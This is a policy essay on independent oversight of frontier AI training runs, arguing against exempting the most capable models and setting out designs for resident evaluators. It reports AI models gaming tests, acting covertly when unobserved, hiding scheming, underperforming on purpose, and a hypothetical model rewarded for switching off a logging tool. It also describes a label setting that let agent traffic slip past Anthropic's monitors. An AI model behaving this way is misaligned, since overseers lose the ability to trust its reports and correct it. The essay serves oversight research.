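Every extra person with access to a model adds some risk that it will be stolen, and the loss would be greatest for the strongest model. A thief who stole a developer's best internal model would get abilities that no customer has, possibly without the safeguards of a public version, while last year's model would be not much better than what anyone can buy.

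This is probably the best argument for an exemption, but it is a reconstruction. Anthropic shares the underlying worry but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Because it can't publish information that would help malicious actors or competitors, it gives evaluators deep access and has them report their evidence and conclusions.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) concedes that outsiders who inspect a frontier training run closely need access to some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the world. But much of it, such as training data and raw chains of thought, is valuable mainly in bulk. A competitor could train an imitation of a model on a huge number of its chains of thought, but could do little with twenty. A developer can therefore protect this material by having evaluators work on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves. Those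 controls don't protect an algorithmic trick or a detail of the architecture, because it may take only a sentence to describe.

The worry about leaks is fairly strong for a few technical facts but weak for the model as a whole. An evaluator can test a checkpoint through an interface the developer runs, without holding a copy of the parameters. The usual protection for the technical facts is a non-disclosure agreement, which is imperfect, but a developer takes a similar risk with its own researchers, who can leave for a competitor.

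There is little evidence about how often evaluators leak. METR disclosed two security incidents this year and believes that neither exposed anything sensitive, but few evaluators have held secrets of this kind for long.

Anthropic also worries about helping other developers go faster. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave this as its reason for redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The worry may well be justified, but it is about what readers of the report could learn. METR had already seen the evidence, so the worry is no reason to deny METR access to the next model.

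Another restriction is on when assessors can publish. In its September principles, OpenAI asks for time to fix findings before they are published, Constantin reports, and its November protocols include disclosure periods. A delay makes sense if a report would show attackers how to get round a safeguard, but less sense if the finding is that training rewarded a model for deceiving its graders, since an attacker could hardly exploit that. If the model were exempt from review, the problem might not be found at all.

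### Delay and the shortage of evaluators

John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says many AI companies believe that oversight will slow them down. He thinks they forget that a model going rogue is also a business risk. Still, a delay matters most for a developer's best model, because the company could lose its lead if that model is held up for a month.

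OpenAI experienced some of this when the government limited the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners, but those officials were deciding who could use a finished model. Apollo Research points out that tests before release cause delays because evaluators must wait for a final or nearly final checkpoint, whereas they can study a training run while it is under way.

METR's study at Anthropic supports this. Going by the dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training two new models during the 11 weeks of the study. Preparing data and sitting for interviews must have taken some of the staff's time, but the study evidently didn't stop the work.

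The longest delays would come from reviews that found something serious, and the developer should probably want a delay in those cases. It would also be odd for Anthropic or OpenAI to treat a few lost days as decisive, since both have supported slower progress across the industry.

Apollo Research wants to do this work, but it is sceptical that outsiders would justify their expense by spotting broken scoring systems early. Developers already look hard for faults that hold back a model's capabilities, and they know their own software far better than outsiders do. Outsiders are most useful for finding faults that developers have less reason to look for.

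The shortage of evaluators is a more serious difficulty. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors with deep access to non-public information check developers' safety claims. They say that one of the most urgent problems for this plan is increasing the number of auditors quickly without lowering their quality.

A poor evaluator could be worse than none if people believe the results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) shows how much results depend on the method of testing. When the UK's AISI raised the budget for simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. A tester with the smaller budget would have underestimated the danger. Tests can also overestimate what a model can do. METR's tests initially suggested that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that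 take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers discounted successes the model got by exploiting flaws in the tests.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. The essay appeared before Anthropic announced its October terms, but Anthropic still grants METR access voluntarily. These are good reasons to want a stronger overseer, but they don't support having no overseer.

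The shortage of skilled evaluators doesn't favour an exemption either. If only a few people can do this work well, they should presumably start with the systems that could do the most damage, but an exemption would limit them to less capable ones. It would also prolong the shortage, because evaluators can't learn to assess frontier training runs without seeing any.

But more access won't necessarily produce better methods. Mother Jones reports that after the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, admitted that he lacked good ways to oversee the actions and goals of large groups of agents. A review of a company's best system could therefore miss a great deal even if the company withheld nothing.

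### Cleared officials and candid records

Some facts about a powerful model may be suitable only for officials with security clearances. This argument is also a reconstruction, though the government's classified cyber tests reflect similar thinking. If a model found a way into the control systems of power stations, a list of the flaws it used would be dangerous in a nonprofit's files. Government agencies have vetted staff and secure buildings, and they can warn the power companies.

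That argument is convincing for the list of flaws, but it doesn't apply to most of what an evaluator would want to know about a training run, such as whether the scoring rewarded deception or whether the company's monitors were switched on. These facts may be commercially sensitive, but they aren't state secrets.

Letting only cleared officials examine the most capable system could also mean that nobody outside the company examines it. Under the June order, developers aren't asked for models they intend to keep internal, and federal testers can't demand them. Any American officials who did examine the system would be working under a White House that has already told its testing centre to stop publishing.

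Staff might also write less down if they knew outsiders could read it. Nobody quoted here makes this argument against covering the strongest models, so it too is a reconstruction. An engineer who suspects that a run has gone wrong may say so frankly in a message to a few colleagues. If she thinks an evaluator will quote her, she may wait until she is sure, or mention it only in person. The company and the evaluator would then both know less about the run.

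No one measured this effect in any of the cases. It would be larger for internal messages and the reasons behind decisions than for checkpoints, records of a model's attempts and monitoring alerts, because software saves those whether or not outsiders will read them. The messages and reasons matter too because, as the researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR, employees can show outsiders what they are missing.

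An exemption from outside evaluation would remove only part of the reason for staff to be cautious about what they write. OpenAI's staff would still have to consider how their messages would look in California's lawsuit. Outside review can also improve a company's records. For example, Anthropic found a fourth security incident while assembling material for METR.

### Risks that arise before release

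The Hugging Face attack is the clearest evidence that an internal model can do damage before any launch. Apollo Research gives another reason to examine training itself. It argues that a finished model can hide scheming from its testers only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and people also can't follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would have done in other situations.

Earlier in the run, one of these conditions may not hold. The model might misbehave clumsily, or write out its plan because it hasn't learned to plan without writing. An evaluator who tested checkpoints from this stage could catch it. Apollo thinks scheming is probably much easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen such a schemer emerge outside experiments, which makes it hard to know what to test for.

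The developer's own repairs can make the finished model harder to judge. Suppose engineers notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning, add training examples with more acceptable reasoning, and see the passages disappear. A month later they find different ones and do the same. Each repair is sensible, but after twenty of them the process has selected for a model whose reasoning looks fine to these engineers, which doesn't guarantee that it is fine. An evaluator with only the finished model would see acceptable reasoning and wouldn't know how much the engineers had done to produce it.

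Examining the developer's record of repairs would help, though Apollo admits that nobody knows how much repair is too much. An evaluator could report that a run had twenty repairs but not whether that number was alarming.

This argument for coverage also depends on outsiders checking often enough. METR's pilot had already ended when OpenAI's agents began using unsanctioned message boards in training.

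### Results from weaker models

Anthropic's own tests suggest that outsiders who review only public models, however carefully, could miss important differences. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2, which Anthropic hasn't released, scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, so someone who tracked those two models would have seen a slight decline.

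thezvi suggests several good reasons why Anthropic might hold Model 2 back. It may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to anyone trying to catch up. The last two are reasons to keep customers away from the model, but they make an independent examination of it more valuable.

Outside experts also seem to have underestimated how much AI was speeding up research. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the difference is large.

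Stronger models may also behave differently because they are better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The model took covert actions more often when they removed its thoughts about being evaluated (24.2%, up from 13.2%) and less often when they inserted such thoughts (18.6%, down from 24.5%).

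Reading a model's reasoning won't always reveal whether it is aware of being evaluated. Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness of evaluation in Mythos Preview's internal computations at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. An evaluator who could only read the text would have missed most of this awareness. Access to the strongest model is therefore much less useful if the evaluator can only send it questions and read the answers.

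Public models still provide some useful evidence, since adding Anthropic's latest internal models changed the estimated rate of progress only modestly. Outsiders who study public models can notice a broad trend, but later and with less confidence than insiders, and they can't learn how a particular internal model behaves.

### Companies that judge themselves

Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. A developer that assesses its own best model has a lot to lose from a bad result. Safety rules contain many borderline questions, and even an honest team under pressure can settle each of them in the company's favour.

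Anthropic will consider its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" met when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company already has.

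METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold, but it uses a slightly different baseline and has a wide margin of error, so reasonable people could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had seen only the redacted report. Without METR's access, though, the public would have had little besides Anthropic's word on whether it had crossed one of its most important thresholds.

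METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, so it would be wrong to conclude that the company was hiding a disaster.

Outsiders also have their own interests. Several people who work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and all three organizations could get more work and influence if audits became normal. In the paper, Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. An auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about something important only at the highest level, and they acknowledge that neither of the top two is feasible yet. For now, an outside review reduces the public's dependence on a developer's word but doesn't end it.

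### Exemptions based on capability

Suppose a rule exempted every model that scored above a certain threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators might spend months on a model just below the threshold, while its more dangerous successor got no outside scrutiny. As models improved, more of them would be exempt. Developers would also have a reason to want their models to score above the threshold, and they would often run the test themselves.

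In the six cases, the closest thing to an exemption for the most capable systems is the term that stops Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. Brundage and colleagues instead recommend their lowest level of assurance for frontier AI in general and a higher one for the companies closest to the state of the art. OpenAI's internal rules also get stricter as its models get more capable.

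A defender of an exemption could reply that leaks become more harmful as models improve, so the risks of review grow along with the benefits. That is true, so the principle alone can't settle the question. The answer also depends on whether the risks or the benefits grow faster.

### A toy calculation

A simple formula shows what the disagreement turns on. Covering a training run is worthwhile if

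p × d × H > q × L + C

Here p is the probability that the run has a serious fault, d is the added chance that outsiders detect it in time, and H is the harm that timely detection would avert. For the drawbacks of review, q is the added probability of a leak, L is the loss from a leak, and C is the burden of the review, including delay. The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

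Let p = 0.05, d = 0.2, H = 1,000, q = 0.01, L = 500 and C = 1. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 10. The expected cost is 0.01 × 500 + 1 = 6, so the review is worthwhile.

| Invented scenario | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Is coverage worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Leak probability doubles to q = 0.02 | 10 | 11 | No |
| Access is so narrow that d = 0.08, with q back at 0.01 | 4 | 6 | No |

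The second row shows the defender's case. A small change in the chance of a leak reverses the result, so the argument for coverage depends partly on good security. In the third row, the review's benefits no longer outweigh its drawbacks because the developer has restricted access so much. Someone who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that outside review doesn't work.

Narrow access would probably also reduce leaks. If q fell to 0.005, the cost would be 3.5 against a benefit of 4, and the review would be barely worthwhile. A restriction therefore helps if it reduces the risk of leaks by much more than it reduces the chance of finding a fault. Keeping bulk data on the developer's machines probably does this, but restricting which employees an evaluator can talk to probably doesn't.

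If a more capable model doubles both H and L in the formula, the benefit is 20 and the cost is 11, so coverage becomes more attractive. With H at 2,000, the harm from a leak (L) would have to rise from 500 to more than 1,900 before an exemption made sense. That could happen if the theft of a model were itself catastrophic, but a defender of an exemption would have to argue that leaks become that harmful, not just more harmful.

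These quantities would be very hard to estimate. An evaluator would have a 90% chance of completing ten reviews without a leak if q were 0.01, and an 82% chance if q were 0.02. Ten clean reviews therefore barely distinguish a leak rate that justifies coverage from one that doesn't. Estimating p and d is no easier, because a fault that nobody detects leaves no record.

The formula omits several benefits of review. One is deterrence, since a team that expects outsiders to read its training records may fix the scoring before the run starts. The review then prevents harm without detecting anything. Evaluators also get better with practice, so an early review can be worth doing even if it finds little.

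Public trust could count on either side. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to make people more confident about investing in AI and using it for important work. That confidence is useful if it is justified, but harmful if it comes from a narrow review of a dangerous system. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which could stop a sound run, and any loss of candour among staff.

It also assumes that the same people bear the costs and receive the benefits. The developer bears most of the cost of a leak or a delay, while a disaster would mostly harm others. If the developer would suffer only a tenth of the harm in the first example, its own expected benefit from the review is 1 and its cost is 6. Even if it judged the risks correctly, it would refuse a review that is worthwhile for society as a whole.

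## How a regime can cover the most capable systems

If developers tend to accept less review than the public needs, it matters a lot who the reviewers are, when they come in, what they can see and where their findings go. Several groups published proposals on these points in 2026. The proposals fit together fairly well, but each leaves out something important.

### Seven choices about an embedded assessment

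Charnock, Williams and colleagues break an embedded assessment down into seven choices, which they want developers and evaluators to settle before work begins.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | From all three, with the access of staff who do similar work |
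| How long do they stay? | For a fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do reviews happen? | When the developer likes, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes, on top of the continuous work |
| What do the terms cover? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | All four, agreed in advance |
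| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or the details | The details, at least every quarter |
| Where do serious concerns go? | Nowhere in particular, to a senior safety employee, to the board, or to government | To the employee, then the board, and eventually to government |

Under the access rule, evaluators should see what the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see. The developer would also grant further requests unless it gave a specific reason for refusing. OpenAI's "proportionate" access reverses this default.

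METR's three weeks inside Anthropic illustrate the difference. Anthropic's monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding agent. METR found that changing a single setting altered the label, which let an agent's traffic bypass the monitors. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who had to justify every request in advance could hardly have known to ask about it.

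Alignment is on the list partly because a developer's own tests can miss bad behaviour even in a model trained to have it. When Anthropic deliberately trained a reward-seeking model, its automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment, even though the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to stay continuously because models, tools and monitors change too quickly for evaluators to learn much about the following month from a three-week visit. They also worry that developers who choose the timing will invite evaluators when they expect a good result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to give meaningful results. That is sensible for testing a finished model, but it lets the developer decide which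 training runs outsiders never examine.

Evaluators who stay at one developer for years can grow too friendly with the people they assess. One remedy is to have colleagues who don't work at the developer check their findings periodically. Another is to rotate the team, though each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems.

The quarterly reports would set out the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations that the developer hasn't yet addressed. The developer would reply publicly, stating which recommendations it accepts, how it will carry them out, and why it rejects the others. These reports are better for holding a developer to account than for stopping a bad run.

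Urgent findings need the escalation route instead. METR's public account of its work at Anthropic doesn't describe what would have happened if the company had refused to fix a flaw. Anthropic did fix one bug, which had left calls by subagents unmonitored, in less than 24 hours. Charnock, Williams and colleagues don't specify which findings are serious enough to go to the board or a government, and evaluators and developers are likely to disagree about this.

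The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluation organisations and researchers, overlaps with much of this. Its main addition is that each developer should host several evaluation organisations and encourage them to share where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. METR's team hadn't expected the acceleration it later measured at Anthropic, so even a good evaluator could benefit from colleagues who start from different assumptions.

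Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) organises evaluations around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. This should produce clearer verdicts than a general inspection. But a developer makes no claims about dangers it hasn't thought of, so evaluators also need time to look for those. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

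### Three scales that measure different things

Two other proposals sort reviews into numbered levels, and Apollo's proposal for training runs sorts them by the kind of evidence.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At level 1, which the group considered the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and assess the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 remove further assumptions, and at level 4 auditors can rule out significant deception by the company.

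*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades how much access to the model, information about it, and time an evaluator receives.

- Access level 1 is black-box access, which means asking questions and reading the answers, with minimal information about the model. They think it could suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
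- Access level 2 adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information. It could suit a model with a significant jump in capability.
- Access level 3 opens the internals fully and lets evaluators train the model further, with comprehensive information. It could suit a step change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluation's result.

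Under this approach, evaluators get more access as models get stronger, which is the reverse of an exemption. But someone has to decide whether a model is a step change before the evaluators have tested it. Evaluators have also had little time in practice. Apollo and the UK's AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest reviews in the paper's classification take more than 20 working days.

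Apollo Research considers three kinds of outside review of a training run. Checkpoint evaluations test intermediate versions of the model. The developer can run a fixed set of outside tests itself, which Apollo thinks developers should start doing right away, or let outside evaluators query the checkpoints and follow up on what they find. In data inspections, evaluators examine the training examples, the reinforcement learning environments and the model's attempts. In process reviews, they read a log of what the developer noticed during the run and how it responded.

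Checkpoint evaluations can already reveal how a model's behavior changes during training. Apollo tested checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3, using extra training to make the model believe that its grader and its developer wanted different things. According to the newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, in one scenario about breaking a promise, an early checkpoint sided with the grader 40% of the time and a late one 87% of the time. This was a single scenario in a run without safety training, so the size of the change may not be typical.

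Data inspections are harder to arrange because they expose more secrets. Apollo suggests starting with the training data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, or with an old run whose secrets have lost value. Old runs are good for developing methods, but a regime that inspected only old runs would exempt whichever model was strongest at the time.

A review can score high on one scale and low on another. For example, an evaluator might have level 3 access to a finished model but know nothing about how engineers repaired it during training, or might have read the log of repairs but never queried the model. For the most capable systems, I think Apollo's categories are the most useful for deciding what to ask for, and the assurance levels are the most useful for telling readers how far to trust the answer.

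None of the scales improves the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are of much use in judging a model outside the settings where evaluators tested it.

### What should trigger a review

If evaluators can't examine everything, a rule has to identify the runs and models that need the most attention. Suppose a developer wants to avoid a review that applies above 10²⁶ training operations. It plans a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations but splits it into three of 5 × 10²⁵ each. Each later run starts from the previous run's final checkpoint, and the developer gives each resulting model a new name. It keeps the final model for its own researchers.

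| Trigger | Can anyone apply it before training? | Does it catch the split run? | Does it catch an internal model? | What else does it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation above a fixed figure | Yes | Only if the count carries over from stage to stage | Yes | Models that are unusually strong for their computation |
| A test score above a fixed threshold | No | Yes | Yes, if the developer must test before internal use | Models that underperform on purpose |
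| The developer's largest run | Yes | Not if each part is smaller than an earlier run | Yes | Smaller runs that start from a better model |
| Stronger than the last model assessed | No | Yes | Yes, if the developer must test before internal use | Weaker models that behave worse |

New York's law already carries the compute count over to later training. A more determined developer could use distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. The new model would have much of the old one's ability but a much smaller compute count of its own.

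Unlike a fixed score, a trigger that compares a model with the last one assessed rises as models improve, so it doesn't need regular updating. It also works when models improve gradually. Suppose a review is due whenever a model is two points stronger on some index, and the developer makes a series of one-point improvements. Comparing each model with the last one assessed triggers a review at the second improvement, while comparing it with its immediate predecessor would never trigger one.

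"Stronger" needs a careful definition, because a newer model can score lower than an older one on a given test. Mythos 5, for example, scored below the earlier Mythos Preview on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. A rule could therefore apply when a model beats the last assessed one on any of several tests, including some the evaluators choose. This rule would still miss a model that was more deceptive but no stronger, so evaluators should also pick some runs at random.

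It is probably best to base advance notice on computation, which is known before training starts, and to base deeper review on a system's strength relative to others. Evaluators who are already on site can begin that review without negotiating a new agreement. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Using this rule to decide which companies to cover would prevent a regime from covering only the one or two leaders, but the state of the art may be an internal model that nobody outside the company has measured.

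### Protecting secrets without an exemption

Other industries let outsiders see valuable secrets under strict conditions. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank gives inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to its systems. In some American patent lawsuits, the other side's experts read source code on a secured computer. They can't take copies away, and every inspection is logged. The patent example is especially relevant because the two sides may be direct competitors.

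An evaluator can still remember a secret, so a developer also has to rely on vetting, confidentiality agreements and cooling-off periods. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects be less likely than the developer's own staff to take secrets to a competitor, since staff may be able to move there directly. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction.

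Redaction protects sensitive information that still reaches a draft report, but the categories of information a developer may redact need to be narrow. Dario Amodei's September proposal would let a developer remove security-sensitive, legally privileged and commercially sensitive information, as well as third parties' confidential information. "Commercially sensitive" could describe nearly everything worth knowing about how a company trains its best model. A narrower rule might protect a particular method or a figure that would help a competitor, while guaranteeing that evaluators can publish the behaviour they found and how serious they think it is.

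A more technical option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory stays encrypted while a program runs. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, used one to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI and its partners called the test double-blind, and *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* summarises the technical reports on it.

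Google didn't want to hand over the model's parameters, and AVERI didn't want to hand over its questions, since a developer that has seen the questions can train a model to pass the test. So they agreed on the code to run in an enclave, and the hardware supplied evidence that the enclave was running that code. Google then loaded the encrypted parameters, and AVERI loaded encrypted questions from an unused reserve of the AILuminate safety test. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

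Each side also had code it wanted to hide from the other, so each could conceal parts of its code as long as those parts could use only approved functions with no route to the network. This didn't fully work in the pilot, and AVERI accepted that some of Google's code stayed outside the check. Google's services also helped to verify the enclave, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent.

The test is good evidence that the method can work, but the public learned nothing from it about how safe the model is, because AVERI gave the results to Google in confidence and nobody published a score. The model was also Google's fastest and cheapest of its generation, small enough to run on one chip. A frontier model would need a cluster of many chips, which the team hopes to use next. The technical report puts the extra computation at under 5%, citing measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia, and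 says that legal agreements and code review were larger burdens.

An enclave might also help with training data. Under one of Apollo's options, evaluators send the developer instructions for an AI grader, such as "flag any attempt in which the model tries to game its training", and the developer returns the scores. The developer would then know exactly what the evaluators were looking for, and the evaluators would have to trust the developer to run the grader properly. An enclave could reduce both problems, but it couldn't prove that the developer had put in all the data. Evaluators would still need a second record to compare the data with, as they had in the Hugging Face investigation.

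### Who pays and who chooses

The evaluators' open letter sets minimum standards for independence. Frontier developers shouldn't own or govern the organisations they host, or do other significant business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on the findings.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's rules don't go far enough, even in AEF-1, its more detailed standard for independent evaluation. He gives the hypothetical example of a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and then evaluates the company with money from a charity run by their father, who was asked to invest in the company. Halfway through the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that donors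 can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Better disclosure rules could fix most of those gaps. He also raises the pressure to go easy on a company to get invited back, which such rules could not fix.

Brundage said that AVERI took no compensation for the Google test. AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives, though it accepts credits for using several companies' models. For auditing on a larger scale, he suggested pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors.

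Under such a rule, developers might pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue or training computation, and an independent body would assign the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and such an organisation could grow into this role. They model it on the PCAOB, the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

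The developer could keep a limited right to object to individual inspectors. States must consent to the inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends to their nuclear sites, partly to protect industrial secrets. A developer might likewise be allowed to reject someone about to join a competitor, provided it gave a reason and accepted a replacement. Assigning inspectors will achieve little, though, as long as only a few organisations can do the work.

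### What resident inspectors can do

The closest models for a permanent oversight team at an AI developer come from nuclear power and banking, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues point to both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners on site at the largest banks it supervises, those with over $500 billion in assets.

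METR's six evaluators at Anthropic can see similar things to resident inspectors. The main difference is that resident inspectors don't need the company's permission. NRC rules give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees and bar the plant from warning staff that an inspector has arrived. Federal law lets national bank examiners question a bank's officers under oath. An AI evaluator can only ask for an interview, and the developer can end the arrangement.

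Inspectors are also backed by an agency that can act on what they find. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, and the Comptroller can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. The individual inspector usually doesn't make that decision, which is sensible because the person who finds a problem isn't always the best judge of the effects of stopping. AI evaluators could work the same way if a government body had the legal power to act on their reports and enough expertise to understand them.

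### One training run, from planning to internal use

The design below combines the proposals above with some details that none of them contains, and no developer or government has adopted it. It assumes that a common fund pays eight resident evaluators from two organisations, that an independent body assigned them, and that a law gives a government agency the power to stop a run.

Suppose a developer plans a ten-week reinforcement learning run that starts from its strongest model.

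| Stage | Who is told | What they see | To whom they report | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The evaluators; the agency gets a short notice | The run's purpose, starting model and expected computation | A senior safety employee | Management or the board |
| The week before training | The evaluators | Randomly chosen training environments, the scoring code and a list of the monitors on each environment | The safety employee, then the board | Management or the board |
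| Training | The evaluators | Weekly checkpoints, random samples of the model's attempts, monitoring alerts and a log of repairs | The safety employee within a day, and the board within three | The safety employee, the board or the agency |
| Before internal use | The evaluators and the board | The final model, including its internals, the safety case and the permissions planned for it | The board | The board or the agency |
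| Internal use | The evaluators; the public learns of the model through quarterly reports | Agents' logs, incidents, and changes to tools or permissions | The board, then the agency if a serious problem remains | The board or the agency |

During the third week of training, the evaluators sample 3,000 of the model's attempts and find nothing alarming. In the fourth week, they find 12 attempts, or 0.4% of a new sample, in which the model switched off a logging tool and received a high score. They tell the safety employee that day. Under terms agreed before the run, training pauses automatically if the model is rewarded for interfering with monitoring, and it stays paused until the directors have met, which they must do within three days.

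The engineers discover that the scoring program counted a missing log as success. They fix the program and restart training from the checkpoint saved in the second week. The evaluators record the fix and test later checkpoints to see whether the tendency returns. The next quarterly report explains that training had rewarded the model for disabling a log, but leaves out how the scoring program works.

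If the directors decide to continue without a repair, the evaluators send a largely unredacted report to the agency, which can extend the pause while it investigates. Without a new law, the evaluators could publish their concerns, but the developer could carry on training.

A larger sample lets evaluators conclude more but costs more to analyse. If one attempt in 1,000 contains a behaviour, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example, though the evaluators also have to recognise it. Analysing about 1,300 transcripts with AI after the Hugging Face incident cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 each. At that rate, analysing 3,000 attempts a week for ten weeks would cost about $9 million. The cost could be much lower, because those transcripts were unusually long and a cheap first search could pick out the ones that need close reading.

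Staff would be harder to find than funding, since five developers would need 40 resident evaluators. Pauses would also burden the developer, especially if many were false alarms. The directors could narrow the automatic rule after a few runs, but not during a dispute.

This design is weakest at its first step, because the evaluators depend on the developer to tell them that a run exists. They could compare the list of declared runs with the total computation used on the company's clusters and ask about any large difference. But METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track internal computation use, and the developer would supply those records too. Only the highest of the four assurance levels would rule out such deception, and nobody can yet provide it. A developer determined to hide a run could probably do so, at least until an employee reported it.
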